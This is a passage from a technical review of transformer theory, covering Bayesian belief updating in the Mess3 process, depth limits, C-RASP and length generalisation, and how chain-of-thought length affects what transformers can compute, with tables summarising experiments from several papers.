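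Their machines belong to a family called Mess3, with three states (A, B and C) and three tokens (a, b and c). At each step, the machine moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the token that matches its state with probability α, and otherwise emits one of the other two, each equally likely. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, it stays in the same state 70% of the time and emits the matching token 60% of the time.

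Bayes' rule gives the ideal belief one token at a time, with each update starting from the result of the previous one. Before any tokens, each state has probability 1/3. After one a, state A has probability 0.6 and the others have 0.2 each. Suppose another a follows. The machine may have moved in between, which lowers the probability of A to 0.48 and raises the others to 0.26 each. Multiplying by the chance that each state emits an a gives 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.288 for A and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052 for each of the others. Dividing 0.288 by the total for all three states, 0.392, gives A a probability of about 0.73.

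A single attention layer can't work this way. At each position it computes a weighted sum in which the contribution of an earlier token depends on that token alone and on the weight it receives. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore replaced the recursion with a sum of independent corrections. If S is the machine's current state and z₁, …, z_d are the tokens so far, the constrained belief is

Pr(S) + Σᵢ [ Pr(S | zᵢ) − Pr(S) ]

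Each term in the sum is the correction that would be right if zᵢ were the only token observed. Older tokens receive smaller corrections because the machine may have changed state since. In Mess3, every step multiplies the deviation from 1/3 by 1 − 3x, which is 0.55 when x = 0.15. A token's influence therefore falls to 0.30 of its original size after two steps, 0.17 after three and 0.05 after five.

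The table gives the probability of state A after a run of a's under each rule, with α = 0.6, and shows where the two rules differ.

| Tokens seen | Bayes' rule | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| a a | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| a a a | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| a very long run | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The sum treats each a as separate evidence, so it overcounts evidence that is largely redundant. For α above about 0.63, the sum can exceed 1. This fits the finding that the formula matched trained networks best for α between 0.2 and 0.6. Tokens in that range are fairly weak evidence (at α = 1/3 they provide none), so the interactions between tokens that the sum omits matter less.

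### Predicted and measured attention

Piotrowski and colleagues used this formula to predict a network's attention weights and value vectors. Attention from later positions to a given token should shrink by a factor of 0.55 per step, regardless of the tokens in the text. The value vectors, which carry what each token contributes, should point in only three directions, one for each token type. Their lengths should vary inversely with the attention they receive from the next position, so that weight times length gives the contribution the formula requires.

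In a one-layer network trained at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the attention weights fell off with distance almost exactly as predicted and hardly depended on the tokens. The value vectors formed three clusters at the corners of a triangle. The second position attended unusually strongly to the first, and the first value vector was correspondingly short. The only mismatch was that the embeddings, the vectors that enter the layer, pointed the opposite way from the prediction at the first two positions. The researchers don't yet understand why.

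The theory also predicts when one attention head is not enough. If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's influence alternates in sign with each step. At x = 0.5, for example, the machine never stays where it is, so the token a is evidence for state A now, for some other state one step later, and, more weakly, for A again a step after that. One head cannot produce this alternation because attention weights cannot be negative, but two heads can if their contributions have opposite signs. As predicted, networks with one head performed worse when x was greater than 1/3, and networks with two heads learned value vectors that pointed in opposite directions.

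This is strong evidence that the form of attention shaped these networks, though not all of it came from predictions made in advance. Piotrowski and colleagues adopted the formula after seeing the exponential decay, and they describe it as an assumption suggested by that match. They did not prove that the sum of corrections gives the lowest loss that attention allows. The sum also describes an intermediate stage rather than the network's output. The feed-forward step after attention bends the constrained beliefs into a shape close to that of the exact Bayesian beliefs, and the final predictions are close to Bayes-optimal. An intermediate error such as 0.93 in place of 0.82 is mostly gone by the end.

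Mess3 is also a task where a depth limit hardly matters. After 20 steps a token's influence has shrunk to less than a hundred-thousandth, so a circuit could ignore all but the last few dozen tokens and look up the answer in a very large table of fixed size. In A5, by contrast, the first move affects the final answer as much as the last one does. So one derivation applies to memory that fades and the other to memory that doesn't.

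The networks were also small, with one layer and vectors of 64 numbers, and the analysis covered sequences of up to ten tokens. The formula no longer corresponds to the network when a layer has many heads, and Piotrowski and colleagues expect deeper networks to behave in ways their analysis does not capture.

### When later layers can use what earlier ones found

Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, extended this approach to several layers. Their networks had to infer a hidden list of weights from noisy examples in the prompt and use it to answer a new question. The constraint is that attention can gather only M numbers from the examples in total. A one-layer network gathers all M at once, while a network with M layers gathers one per layer, so each measurement can depend on the earlier results.

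Whether this flexibility helps depends on the weights. If they follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the uncertainty that remains after a measurement does not depend on its outcome, so all the measurements can be planned in advance and one layer is optimal. Raj and Reddy constructed a case where outcomes do matter. Each list of weights corresponds to a path through a tree with eight left-or-right choices, and only the weights along the path are nonzero. The sign of the top weight shows which branch to measure next. A network with several layers can follow the path, while a one-layer network has to measure mixtures of all the branches at a level, where noise soon hides the signal. Noise limits the one-layer strategy to about 2.8 levels of the tree and the multi-layer one to about 5.6.

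Trained networks mostly matched the predicted losses. For the Gaussian distribution, depth made no difference. On the tree, one-layer networks matched the loss of the best fixed strategy the researchers found, and deep networks did better. But the deep networks fell short of the adaptive strategy. Raj and Reddy checked that neither the finite number of examples nor overly simple feed-forward steps could explain the difference. That points to a training gap, although they leave open whether another architecture would do better under the same constraints.

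They also swapped parts of the computation between prompts. When they gave a network the measurement choices it had computed for a different path, its error rose most if the two paths diverged early and the swap began in an early layer, as one would expect if later measurements depend on earlier ones. The main results come from a purpose-built network with linear attention, which pools information without the softmax, but the advantage of depth also appeared in more conventional designs.

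### Measured distances from the Bayes-optimal predictor

On some tasks the Bayes-optimal predictor is computable, so researchers can measure a model's total distance from it without deriving a constrained optimum. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) did this for random sources whose parameters change with every sequence. Their reference predictor is given how the sources are generated but not the current source's parameters. They measured regret, the extra bits per token compared with a predictor that is also given those parameters.

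In the hardest case, each of 16 labels stands for a hidden pair. One member of the pair has two possible values, the other has eight, and each follows its own random process. The table that links pairs to labels changes with every sequence, so the network has to infer from the text which labels belong together.

| Predictor | Regret after 1,024 tokens, in bits |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
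| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers, two runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian predictor that knows the rule | 0.038 |

The two-layer networks did no better than a predictor that doesn't capture the structure, and the eight-layer networks came within about 0.002 bits of the optimum. But the eight-layer networks also trained on four times as many sequences and with a different schedule, so depth may not explain all of the improvement. On an easier source, in which the table never changes, networks trained on equal amounts of data had a largest gap of 0.124 bits with two layers and between 0.04 and 0.05 bits with four. The extra layers also add parameters, so even this comparison doesn't isolate depth.

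Feder and Urbanke tested whether the networks also shared the reference predictor's errors by running them on sources they had not trained on, where the reference predictor does badly. When they scrambled the labels of the easier source, theory predicted a long-run regret of 2.237 bits for the reference predictor. After 1,024 tokens, its regret was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. When both components of the source changed partway through a sequence, the predicted extra regret was 0.345 bits and the transformer's was 0.350. The network had learned the optimal reference predictor's assumptions, including those that were wrong for these sources, which is better evidence for an optimality explanation than low loss alone.

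Other measurements show a shortfall that grows with prompt length. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, had transformers infer curves from noisy points and counted how many points they needed to reach a given accuracy. The transformers needed at most 10% more points than the Bayes-optimal method for easy accuracy targets, but about 45% more for the hardest. The inefficiency appeared even at prompt lengths within the training range.

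A constant extra error is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the optimal method's error after t points is C/t and the transformer's is C/t + e. To reach error q, the transformer needs q/(q − e) times as many points. If q is 11 times e, that is 10% more, and if q is about 3.2 times e, it is 45% more. Joo and Klabjan prove a general version of this result, assuming that the extra error never falls below some positive value. They found that larger models and longer training prompts reduced the extra error but did not make it vanish as prompts grew. They conclude that the inefficiency is intrinsic to learning from a prompt, but they prove the theorem by assuming that the extra error persists, so it does not show where the error comes from.

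Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate two possible sources. For a simplified transformer that averages m learned features over the examples in its prompt, they prove that the expected gap from the Bayes-optimal predictor is at most of the order of

m^(−c) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where N is the number of training prompts, p is their length, and c depends on the smoothness and dimension of the task. (The formula leaves out logarithmic factors.) The first term is due to the architecture and shrinks as the network gets more features. The others are due to limited training data, and the middle one grows with m, because more features take more data to learn. If c is 1/2, four times as many features halve the first term and quadruple the second. Since this is an upper bound, it shows how small the gap can become but not that any gap must remain.

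### A price on complexity

A constraint can also be a penalty, as mental effort is in resource-rational analysis. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) penalize complexity instead of restricting predictors to a class, so a simpler predictor can be the better choice even if a more complicated one fits the data more closely.

Feder and Urbanke describe training in similar terms. A randomly initialised architecture favours some predictors over others, and the number of training sequences a network needs depends on how complicated its target is relative to that architecture. This is consistent with their results, in which the hidden pairs took more layers and more data to learn than structure visible in the tokens. A network limited by training data should come closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor as the data grows, whereas if the conjecture holds,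 no amount of data would lift a one-pass transformer above 1/60 on long random sequences in A5.

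## Do narrower classes predict what trained transformers learn?

If a task is in TC0, then for each input length there is a shallow circuit that solves it. A trained network usually learns from short inputs and must then handle longer ones with the same weights, which is harder. Length generalisation is success on inputs longer than any seen in training.

TC0 is a poor guide to what trained transformers learn. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on 25 tasks, all in TC0, with inputs of up to 50 symbols. The transformers generalised to inputs of up to 150 symbols on 18 tasks but not on the other seven. AC0 does not separate the two groups either, because the transformers failed to generalise on binary addition, which is in AC0, and succeeded on majority, which is not.

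### Programs that only count

In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a simple program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, can solve. RASP-L mainly restricts how a program may use positions. One simple RASP-L program sorts a list of distinct numbers by repeatedly choosing the smallest number larger than the last one it wrote.

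Huang and colleagues found two gaps in this proposal. Nobody had proved a link between simple programs and generalisation, and RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so it was hard to show that a task such as parity has no RASP-L program.

Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP (short for "counting RASP") in 2024. A C-RASP program is a list of lines, each of which computes a value at every position i of the input. A line can check which symbol is at position i, combine earlier true-or-false values, count the positions up to i where an earlier line is true, or add, subtract or compare counts. The program accepts an input if its last line is true at the last position.

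The following program checks whether every bracket in a string has a partner in the right order. The table shows the program's values on the string `)(`.

| Line | 1st symbol: ( | 2nd: ) | 3rd: ) | 4th: ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of left brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2. Number of right brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Is line 2 greater than line 1? | no | no | yes | no |
| 4. Number of positions so far where line 3 is true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
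| 5. Are lines 1 and 2 equal, and is line 4 zero? | no | yes | no | no |

The string contains two opening and two closing brackets, so comparing the totals would not reveal the mistake. Line 4 still records that the third symbol is a closing bracket with no earlier opening bracket to match, so the program rejects the string.

A transformer can run this program in two layers. If a position attends equally to all positions so far, it gets the fraction of left brackets and the fraction of right brackets. Comparing these fractions gives the same result as comparing the counts, because both are divided by the same total. Line 4 counts the results of such comparisons, so it needs a second layer. The depth of a C-RASP program is its number of levels of nested counts, which is two here. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), the transformer needs vectors with at most about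 twice as many entries as the program has variables.

Huang and colleagues added two kinds of tests on positions. Periodic tests check, for example, whether position i is even, and local tests look at the position a fixed distance from i, such as the one just before it. To find out whether a string contains "ab", a program can use a local test to count the b's that come right after an a.

| Class | What programs can use | A task inside | A task outside |
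|---|---|---|---|
| RASP-L | restricted operations on positions | sorting distinct numbers | hard to prove for any task |
| C-RASP | counts | majority | strings of even length |
| C-RASP with positions | counts, periodic tests and local tests | strings of even length | parity |
| C-RASP of depth k | counts nested at most k deep | strings with k alternating runs of a's and b's | strings with k + 1 such runs |

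### Why some simple tasks have no program

Strings of a's differ only in their length n, so on long strings of this kind, every comparison of counts in a C-RASP program becomes an inequality in n, such as 2n − 7 ≥ 100. Once n is large enough, each inequality is either always true or always false. Beyond some length, the program therefore accepts all such strings or none, so it can't test whether the length is even, because the correct answer changes with each added a.

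With a periodic test, a program can solve this task by checking whether the last position is even. But periodic and local tests don't help with parity. If every 1 in a string is surrounded by the same, suitably chosen number of 0s, the 1s all fall at the same point in the program's period and are too far apart for a local test to connect them. Their positions then add no information, and the program again has to tell an even number of 1s from an odd number by comparing counts.

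A program can't copy arbitrary strings of zeros and ones because its counts hold too little information. At any position in the second half of an input, it can use only a fixed number of counts from the first half, plus a few nearby symbols. If the first half has 1,000 symbols, each count takes about ten bits, while a random string of that length contains 1,000 bits. However many counts a program uses, a long enough string contains more information than they can hold. Addition is at least as hard, because adding zero to a number copies it. However, a program can copy a string in which no symbol occurs twice, by finding where the last symbol it wrote appears in the input and writing the one after it.

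C-RASP also has no program for the light with an "on" button and an "off" button if any amount of time can pass between presses. Attending to the most recent press works only if attention strongly favours later positions at any distance. C-RASP's local tests miss a press that is too far back, and its counts give all earlier presses the same weight. Nesting counts k levels deep is enough to follow up to k changes of state, but no fixed program can follow an unlimited number of changes.

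C-RASP and the explanation based on average sensitivity make different predictions for this example. In a random sequence, usually only the last few symbols affect the light, so the task has low average sensitivity and should be easy according to that explanation. C-RASP predicts that transformers will fail to generalise on it, and they did fail in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

### What an idealised learner would find

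To connect these programs to training, Huang and colleagues analysed an idealised learner that penalises complexity. For each n, the learner considers transformers that can read up to n symbols, keeps those that give the right output on every input of up to n/2 symbols, and chooses one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The complexity score includes the number of layers and heads, the number of bits, the size of the weights, and how strongly positions attend to each other because of their positional encodings alone, but not the length of the vectors.

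If a C-RASP program with positions solves the task, then for all large enough n the chosen transformer is right on every input of up to n symbols, twice the length seen in training. The proof works by elimination. Because one program covers all lengths, the learner never needs to exceed a fixed level of complexity, and only finitely many algorithms fall within that limit. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough to expose all those mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

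The theorem guarantees less about tasks without a C-RASP program. For copying and addition, Huang and colleagues proved that complexity must grow without limit as the inputs get longer. The learner might still succeed on these tasks at twice the training length, but it must fail at lengths far beyond it. For some other tasks, failure is only predicted, because the theorem's guarantee covers a class that may be larger than C-RASP.

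Real training uses only a sample of the possible inputs and does not necessarily find the least complex solution. Standard training also has no such penalty on attention between positions. Huang and colleagues argue that wide networks have a similar bias anyway, because the random encodings of different positions start out almost unrelated. Their theorem covers models that learn a separate vector for each position and models with no position encodings. It assumes attention gets sharper as inputs get longer and allows units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. These units keep a small difference between two counts from fading on long inputs, but real transformers generally lack them.

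### Tests on 25 tasks

Huang and colleagues trained networks from scratch on eight algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and addition, and 17 regular languages from an earlier benchmark. They tested the networks on inputs of length 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. During training, they placed each input at a random point in a longer window so that the vectors for late positions also got some training. For the regular languages, the network had to predict at every step which symbols could come next, and a single mistake made the whole string count as wrong.

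Networks with learned positions generalised on every task for which the researchers had found a C-RASP program with positions, and on none of those for which they had proved that no such program exists. For C-RASP with positions and each circuit class, the table gives the number of tasks on which membership in the class correctly predicts success or failure.

| Predict success if the task is in | 8 algorithmic tasks | 17 regular languages | All 25 |
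|---|---|---|---|
| TC0 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| AC0 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| C-RASP with positions | 8 | 17 | 25 |

Membership in AC0 is thus no better a predictor than assuming success every time. Dot-depth, an older measure of the complexity of regular languages, also fails to separate the languages on which the transformers generalised from those on which they failed. They generalised on a language of dot-depth 12 (brackets nested up to 12 deep) but failed on the light, which has dot-depth 2. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, do well on all 17 languages.

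Networks without position encodings generalised on tasks that can be solved by a program that uses no positions. The prediction is less certain for a task that interleaves three majority votes, because Huang and colleagues found no such program but did not prove that none exists.

The experiments show what well-chosen networks can do, but they don't measure how often an ordinary training run generalises. Huang and colleagues chose the number of layers and other settings by accuracy on lengths 51 to 100, so only the longer inputs give an independent test. They also mostly averaged over five runs that had reached 100% accuracy on the training lengths. Although these choices favoured success, the networks still failed on the seven excluded tasks.

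Where several settings did equally well, the researchers took the smallest network, so its depth roughly indicates how many layers a task needs. Majority and sorting each took one layer. Copying distinct symbols took two, as in the known construction, where the first layer records the previous symbol and the second finds a match. Depth is less informative for the regular languages. In strings of the form a…ab…bc…cd…de…e, the current letter alone determines which letters may follow, so the task needs no counting, yet the network had four layers.

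*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), a larger follow-up, found the same division. It gives a polynomial-time procedure for deciding whether a regular language has a C-RASP program, so researchers can make the prediction before training. In its experiments, transformers generalised reliably to much longer strings for languages in the class, but for other languages accuracy collapsed just beyond the training length. The theory behind the procedure resembles the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition without the memory unit (the light with two buttons).

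### One layer for each level of counting

In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) derived how many layers a task needs. They proved that C-RASP programs of depth k recognise exactly the languages that transformers with k layers recognise. These transformers have no position encodings. They round numbers to a fixed number of bits, except for the sums over positions inside attention, so that they can count on long inputs.

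The proof translates both sides into a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what has happened up to the current position, such as "there have been more a's than b's so far". With a fixed number of bits, the query vector at a position can take only finitely many values. For each value, the sums in attention can be computed by counting the positions that have certain properties, which the logic can do. Yang and colleagues mention other exact matches between versions of the transformer and logics, including one by Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell from 2025.

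In the other direction, a transformer has to compare two counts using their difference divided by the number of positions. On a long input, this fraction is so small that rounding to the nearest available number would turn it into zero. The transformers in the proof always round down, so 0.0001 becomes 0 but −0.0001 becomes the nearest negative number they can store. They can therefore distinguish a negative difference from a zero or positive one at any input length.

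Yang and colleagues used strings of alternating runs to show that each extra layer adds expressive power. The language Lₖ contains the strings that start with a and have k alternating runs of a's and b's. For example, L₃ contains aabba. A program of depth k can recognise Lₖ by nesting counts, one for each run.

The proof that depth k − 1 is not enough treats a string as a path on a grid, with a step to the right for each a and a step up for each b. Each comparison at the innermost level of the program corresponds to a straight line across the grid. There are only finitely many lines, so some rectangles of any size have no line crossing them. While the path stays inside such a rectangle, the results of the innermost comparisons don't change, so constants can replace them, which removes one level of counting. Repeating this step eventually leaves a program with a single level, which can't distinguish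 ab from ba in the middle of a string because the counts are the same, even though swapping the letters can change the number of runs.

Unlike the lower bound on depth for k-hop questions, this result does not depend on a conjecture, and it applies to a single set of weights for inputs of all lengths.

The experiments used a slightly easier task, in which the network reads a string from Lₖ and decides at each position whether the string could end there. For L₃, the string could end if the current letter is an a and a b has come before, which takes one count to check. For L₄, the current letter must be a b and some earlier a must have a b before it, which takes two nested counts. In general, this task needs exactly k − 2 layers.

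For each language, Yang and colleagues trained transformers with one to ten layers on 800 strings of 201 to 250 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 400 symbols. A string counted as correct only if the network was right at every position.

| Language | Layers derived | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with the derived number |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₃ | 1 | not tested | 100% |
| L₄ | 2 | 22% | 100% |
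| L₅ | 3 | 51% | 100% |
| L₆ | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| L₇ | 5 | 49% | 100% |
| L₈ | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| L₉ | 7 | 66% | 95% |
| L₁₀ | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| L₁₁ | 9 | 31% | 96% |
| L₁₂ | 10 | 27% | 62% |

Up to L₁₁, the derived number of layers gave at least 95% accuracy and one layer fewer gave at most 77%. The clear exception is L₁₂, where ten layers should be enough but reached only 62%. For L₁₁, adding a tenth layer lowered accuracy from 96% to 89%, although a deeper network can compute everything that a shallower one can. In both cases, training failed to find a more accurate solution that the network can express. Yang and colleagues suggest that width, the variety of the training data and how deep networks train may also affect accuracy.

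The theory does not predict the accuracies in the third column. It implies only that a network with too few layers fails on at least one string. The experiments support the stronger claim that training finds solutions that work at all lengths if the network is deep enough to represent them, and usually finds nothing as good if it is too shallow.

The match also depends on leaving out position encodings. A program that can look one position back can count the places where the letter changes, however many runs there are. Yang and colleagues proved that the same hierarchy holds for three common kinds of encoding, including the now-standard rotary encoding, on a harder version of the task that allows any number of filler symbols between the letters. They did not test this version because they expected failures to appear only on extremely long inputs.

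### How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees generalisation once the training inputs are long enough, but does not specify that length. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the guarantee as a statement about a series of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that eventually converge on one algorithm. For a single network trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, the theorem therefore does not establish whether 50 is enough.

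*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive account of length generalisation its authors know of. It also reports that no algorithm can compute, for every C-RASP program, how long training inputs must be for a transformer to generalise to longer ones. For a restricted version of C-RASP with finite precision, researchers have found an exponential bound on this length. The bound is tight, so some programs do need training inputs that long, but in practice transformers often generalise after training on much shorter ones. The theory is therefore much better at predicting which tasks transformers will generalise on than at predicting how long the training inputs must be.

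The paper proposes measuring strings by their compressed length. For example, a thousand a's followed by a thousand b's can be compressed to a¹⁰⁰⁰b¹⁰⁰⁰. Under this measure, the required length is only polynomial.

These predictions are harder to test on large language models, which have been trained on a huge variety of text. The networks of Huang and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues each learned one artificial task from scratch. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) studies how pretraining affects what transformers can do, using C-RASP with positions as its framework. It argues that transformers can represent tasks outside the class, but that longer inputs then require a larger model or larger weights, so a learner that prefers simple solutions will not generalise to them. On this argument, a large model could still copy repetitive strings or add numbers at the lengths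 common in its training data, but its errors should increase beyond those lengths. Outsiders usually cannot check this because they don't have the training data.

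## What does a chain of thought add, and how long must it be?

The limits described so far apply to a single pass. A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and reads back as input. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use the results recorded in earlier tokens.

Within one pass, only layers 11 and above can use a result computed at layer 10. If the model writes the result as a token, the next pass receives it at the first layer. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. With L layers and a chain of T tokens, the longest sequence of dependent steps grows from L to about L × (T + 1). For an 80-layer model, a chain of 1,000 tokens increases that length from 80 steps to about 80,000.

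### A running product, token by token

With the five cups, move A rotates the first three positions and move B rotates the last three. A model can find the result of A, B, B, A, B by writing the new arrangement after every move.

| Pass | Latest arrangement | Next move | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abcde | A | cabde |
| 2 | cabde | B | caebd |
| 3 | caebd | B | cadeb |
| 4 | cadeb | A | dcaeb |
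| 5 | dcaeb | B | dcbae |

Each pass needs only the latest arrangement and the next move. With 60 arrangements and two moves, a table of 120 rows covers every case, and the feed-forward step can store it. A longer sequence takes more passes, but each pass does the same work. Each token in the chain carries log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits, and later passes need no other information about the earlier moves. With this chain, the lowest possible loss on long sequences in A5 is zero, compared with 5.91 bits in one pass if TC0 and NC1 differ.

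The harder part is finding the next move, because pass 700 has to read the 700th move in the prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solve this with the layer-norm hash. A transformer counts by averaging, so it gets fractions whose denominators depend on the position. The number 3 may appear as 3/7 at one position and 3/20 at another. If those positions also hold 1/7 and 1/20, the pairs (3/7, 1/7) and (3/20, 1/20) point in the same direction as (3, 1), and layer normalisation rescales both to the same vector. The dot product of two of these rescaled vectors is 1 if the numbers are equal and smaller otherwise, so hard attention picks the right position.

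The match between 3 and 4 is 0.997, but the match between 1,000 and 1,001 falls short of 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³, which the common 16-bit format cannot represent. The proof allows precision to grow with the length of the text, but a real model would need another way to track positions in a long prompt.

### Simulating a Turing machine

The same method lets a transformer imitate any computer program. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into cells. At each step its head reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell.

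A transformer cannot go back and change a token, so it can't overwrite a cell. Instead, it writes a log of changes, with one token per step that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise how the next pass works out what the head is reading:

1. Add up the recorded moves to find the head's current position.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
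3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote there.

Suppose the log shows that the machine wrote X in cell 0 and moved right, wrote Y in cell 1 and moved right, then wrote Z in cell 2 and moved left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, so it now reads Y. A cell the head has never visited still holds its original input symbol or a blank. The feed-forward step then applies the machine's rules to the state and the symbol to produce the next token.

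In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, one attention head averages the moves, the layer-norm hash matches positions, and a small extra term favours later steps. Each step of the machine takes one token, and the same weights work for all input lengths. The construction uses average-hard attention, a mask that hides each position from itself, and layer normalisation that can act on a chosen part of a vector.

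A Turing machine can also imitate the transformer. For each of the n + t tokens in the input and the chain, it goes through all the earlier ones, which takes about (n + t)² steps. If CoT(t) is the class of problems that transformers solve with t(n) tokens of chain, then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

where TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine solves in a number of steps proportional to t(n), and the class on the right allows extra logarithmic factors.

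Li and colleagues instead use the chain of thought to simulate a circuit. Each token gives the value of one gate, and the position encodings store which gate comes next and where its inputs are. A circuit with T gates therefore needs about T tokens, however deep it is. This works even with constant precision, but each input length has its own circuit and so needs its own network.

### What chains of different lengths can do

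| Tokens in the chain | What transformers can compute | Main assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | nothing outside AC0 | constant precision | Li and colleagues |
| Proportional to log n | nothing outside TC0 | logarithmic precision, no exponents | Li and colleagues |
| Proportional to n | all regular languages, and everything a Turing machine does in linear time | logarithmic precision, average-hard attention | Merrill and Sabharwal |
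| Any power of n | exactly P | logarithmic precision, average-hard attention | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Any power of n | exactly the problems with polynomial-size circuits | constant precision, a separate network for each length | Li and colleagues |
| Unlimited | everything a Turing machine can compute | softmax attention, logarithmic precision | Kolaitis and Sengupta |

A chain of about log n tokens adds so little because a shallow circuit can try every possible chain at once. For an input of 1,024 symbols and a chain of ten tokens, with each token being one of 60 arrangements, there are 60¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ possible chains. This is about the sixth power of 1,024, so the circuit still has polynomial size. For each candidate, the circuit checks in parallel whether the transformer would have produced each token after the ones before it. Exactly one candidate passes, and the circuit reads the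 answer from it. With a chain of n tokens, the number of candidates grows exponentially, so this method no longer gives a circuit of polynomial size.

With constant precision, a linear chain certainly adds power, because it makes parity solvable and parity is not in AC0. With logarithmic precision, the extra power on regular languages depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that transformers can solve more problems as chains grow beyond linear length. Increasing any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n tokens to r(n)^(1+ε) makes new problems solvable, however small the positive number ε is. For example, transformers can solve some problems with a chain of n^1.01 tokens that they can't solve with one proportional to n.

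The proof starts from a coarser result. Comparison with Turing machines shows that r⁹ tokens solve problems that r tokens do not. Suppose that raising the exponent from 1 to 1 + ε added nothing. Appending blank symbols makes an input longer, so the same number of steps becomes a smaller power of its length. Le and colleagues use this to show that raising the exponent from 1 + ε to 1 + 2ε would also add nothing, and so on for every further increase. This contradicts the coarser result. The argument shows that some problems need the larger exponent, but it doesn't give a familiar example.

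These results change the kind of limit that depth imposes in an optimality explanation. Resource-rational analysis treats some limits as fixed and others as trade-offs, in which an agent weighs better performance against the resources it uses. Depth is a fixed limit in one pass but becomes a trade-off with a chain of thought, because any problem in P is within reach of a model that writes enough tokens. Problems with no known fast method, such as factoring a 600-digit number, remain out of reach.

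### How long the chain must be

The constructions show that a chain of a certain length is enough. Proving that a shorter chain would fail is harder, and *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers have found few such lower bounds.

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved several lower bounds on chain length for unique hard attention, where each head copies from a single position. Their main theorem concerns chains whose length grows more slowly than the input length n. If such a chain solves a task, then on long inputs it is possible to choose 1% of the symbols, or any other small share, and set them so that the rest no longer affect the answer.

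The proof extends Hahn's argument about parity, in which fixing some input symbols makes the network depend on only a few of the others. The first token of the chain then depends on only those few symbols, so fixing them too determines the token. The same holds for each later token. If each token requires fixing 1,000 more symbols, then 50,000 symbols out of a million determine a 50-token chain and the answer.

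Parity does not allow this, because a single free bit can still change the answer. A chain for parity must therefore grow in proportion to n, and writing the running parity after each bit achieves that growth rate. The bound does not follow just from parity's dependence on every bit, because whether all n bits are 1 also depends on every bit, and one head can determine that without a chain by looking for a 0.

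Under unique hard attention, a regular language needs no chain of thought if it is in AC0, and otherwise needs a chain of length proportional to n. Multiplying two numbers and finding the median of a list also require chains of at least linear length. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning*, deciding whether one node leads to another in a directed graph without cycles takes a chain of length proportional to |E| log |V|, where |E| is the number of edges and |V| the number of nodes. This is also roughly linear in the input length, because naming each node takes about log |V| symbols.

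These bounds depend on hard attention. With softmax attention, four layers can compute parity without a chain, so the theorem does not prove that a real transformer needs one. Amiri and colleagues argue that hard attention is still informative because many heads in trained models concentrate on a few positions. Training also rarely finds the softmax solutions for parity on long strings. A chain removes that difficulty because each running parity depends only on the previous one and the next bit. A model may therefore benefit from a chain on parity even though the TC0 bound does not rule out computing parity without one.

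For softmax attention and the word problem of A5, the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ implies only that a chain of length proportional to log n is too short. Depth can also reduce the number of tokens needed. A transformer with 33 layers can track 64 moves in one pass, by the guarantee for bounded lengths. In principle it could write one arrangement for every 64 moves, so 1,024 moves would take 16 tokens instead of 1,024. Trained networks need much longer chains. In the parity experiments of Amiri and colleagues, they succeeded only when the chain included at least about every third running parity.

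### One long chain or many short ones

A model can also divide its tokens among many separate attempts and take a majority vote. This takes less compute per token, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones in its own chain, and short chains have fewer of them. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on graphs. The model gets a shuffled list of a graph's links, a starting node and two target nodes, and must decide which target is connected to the starting node.

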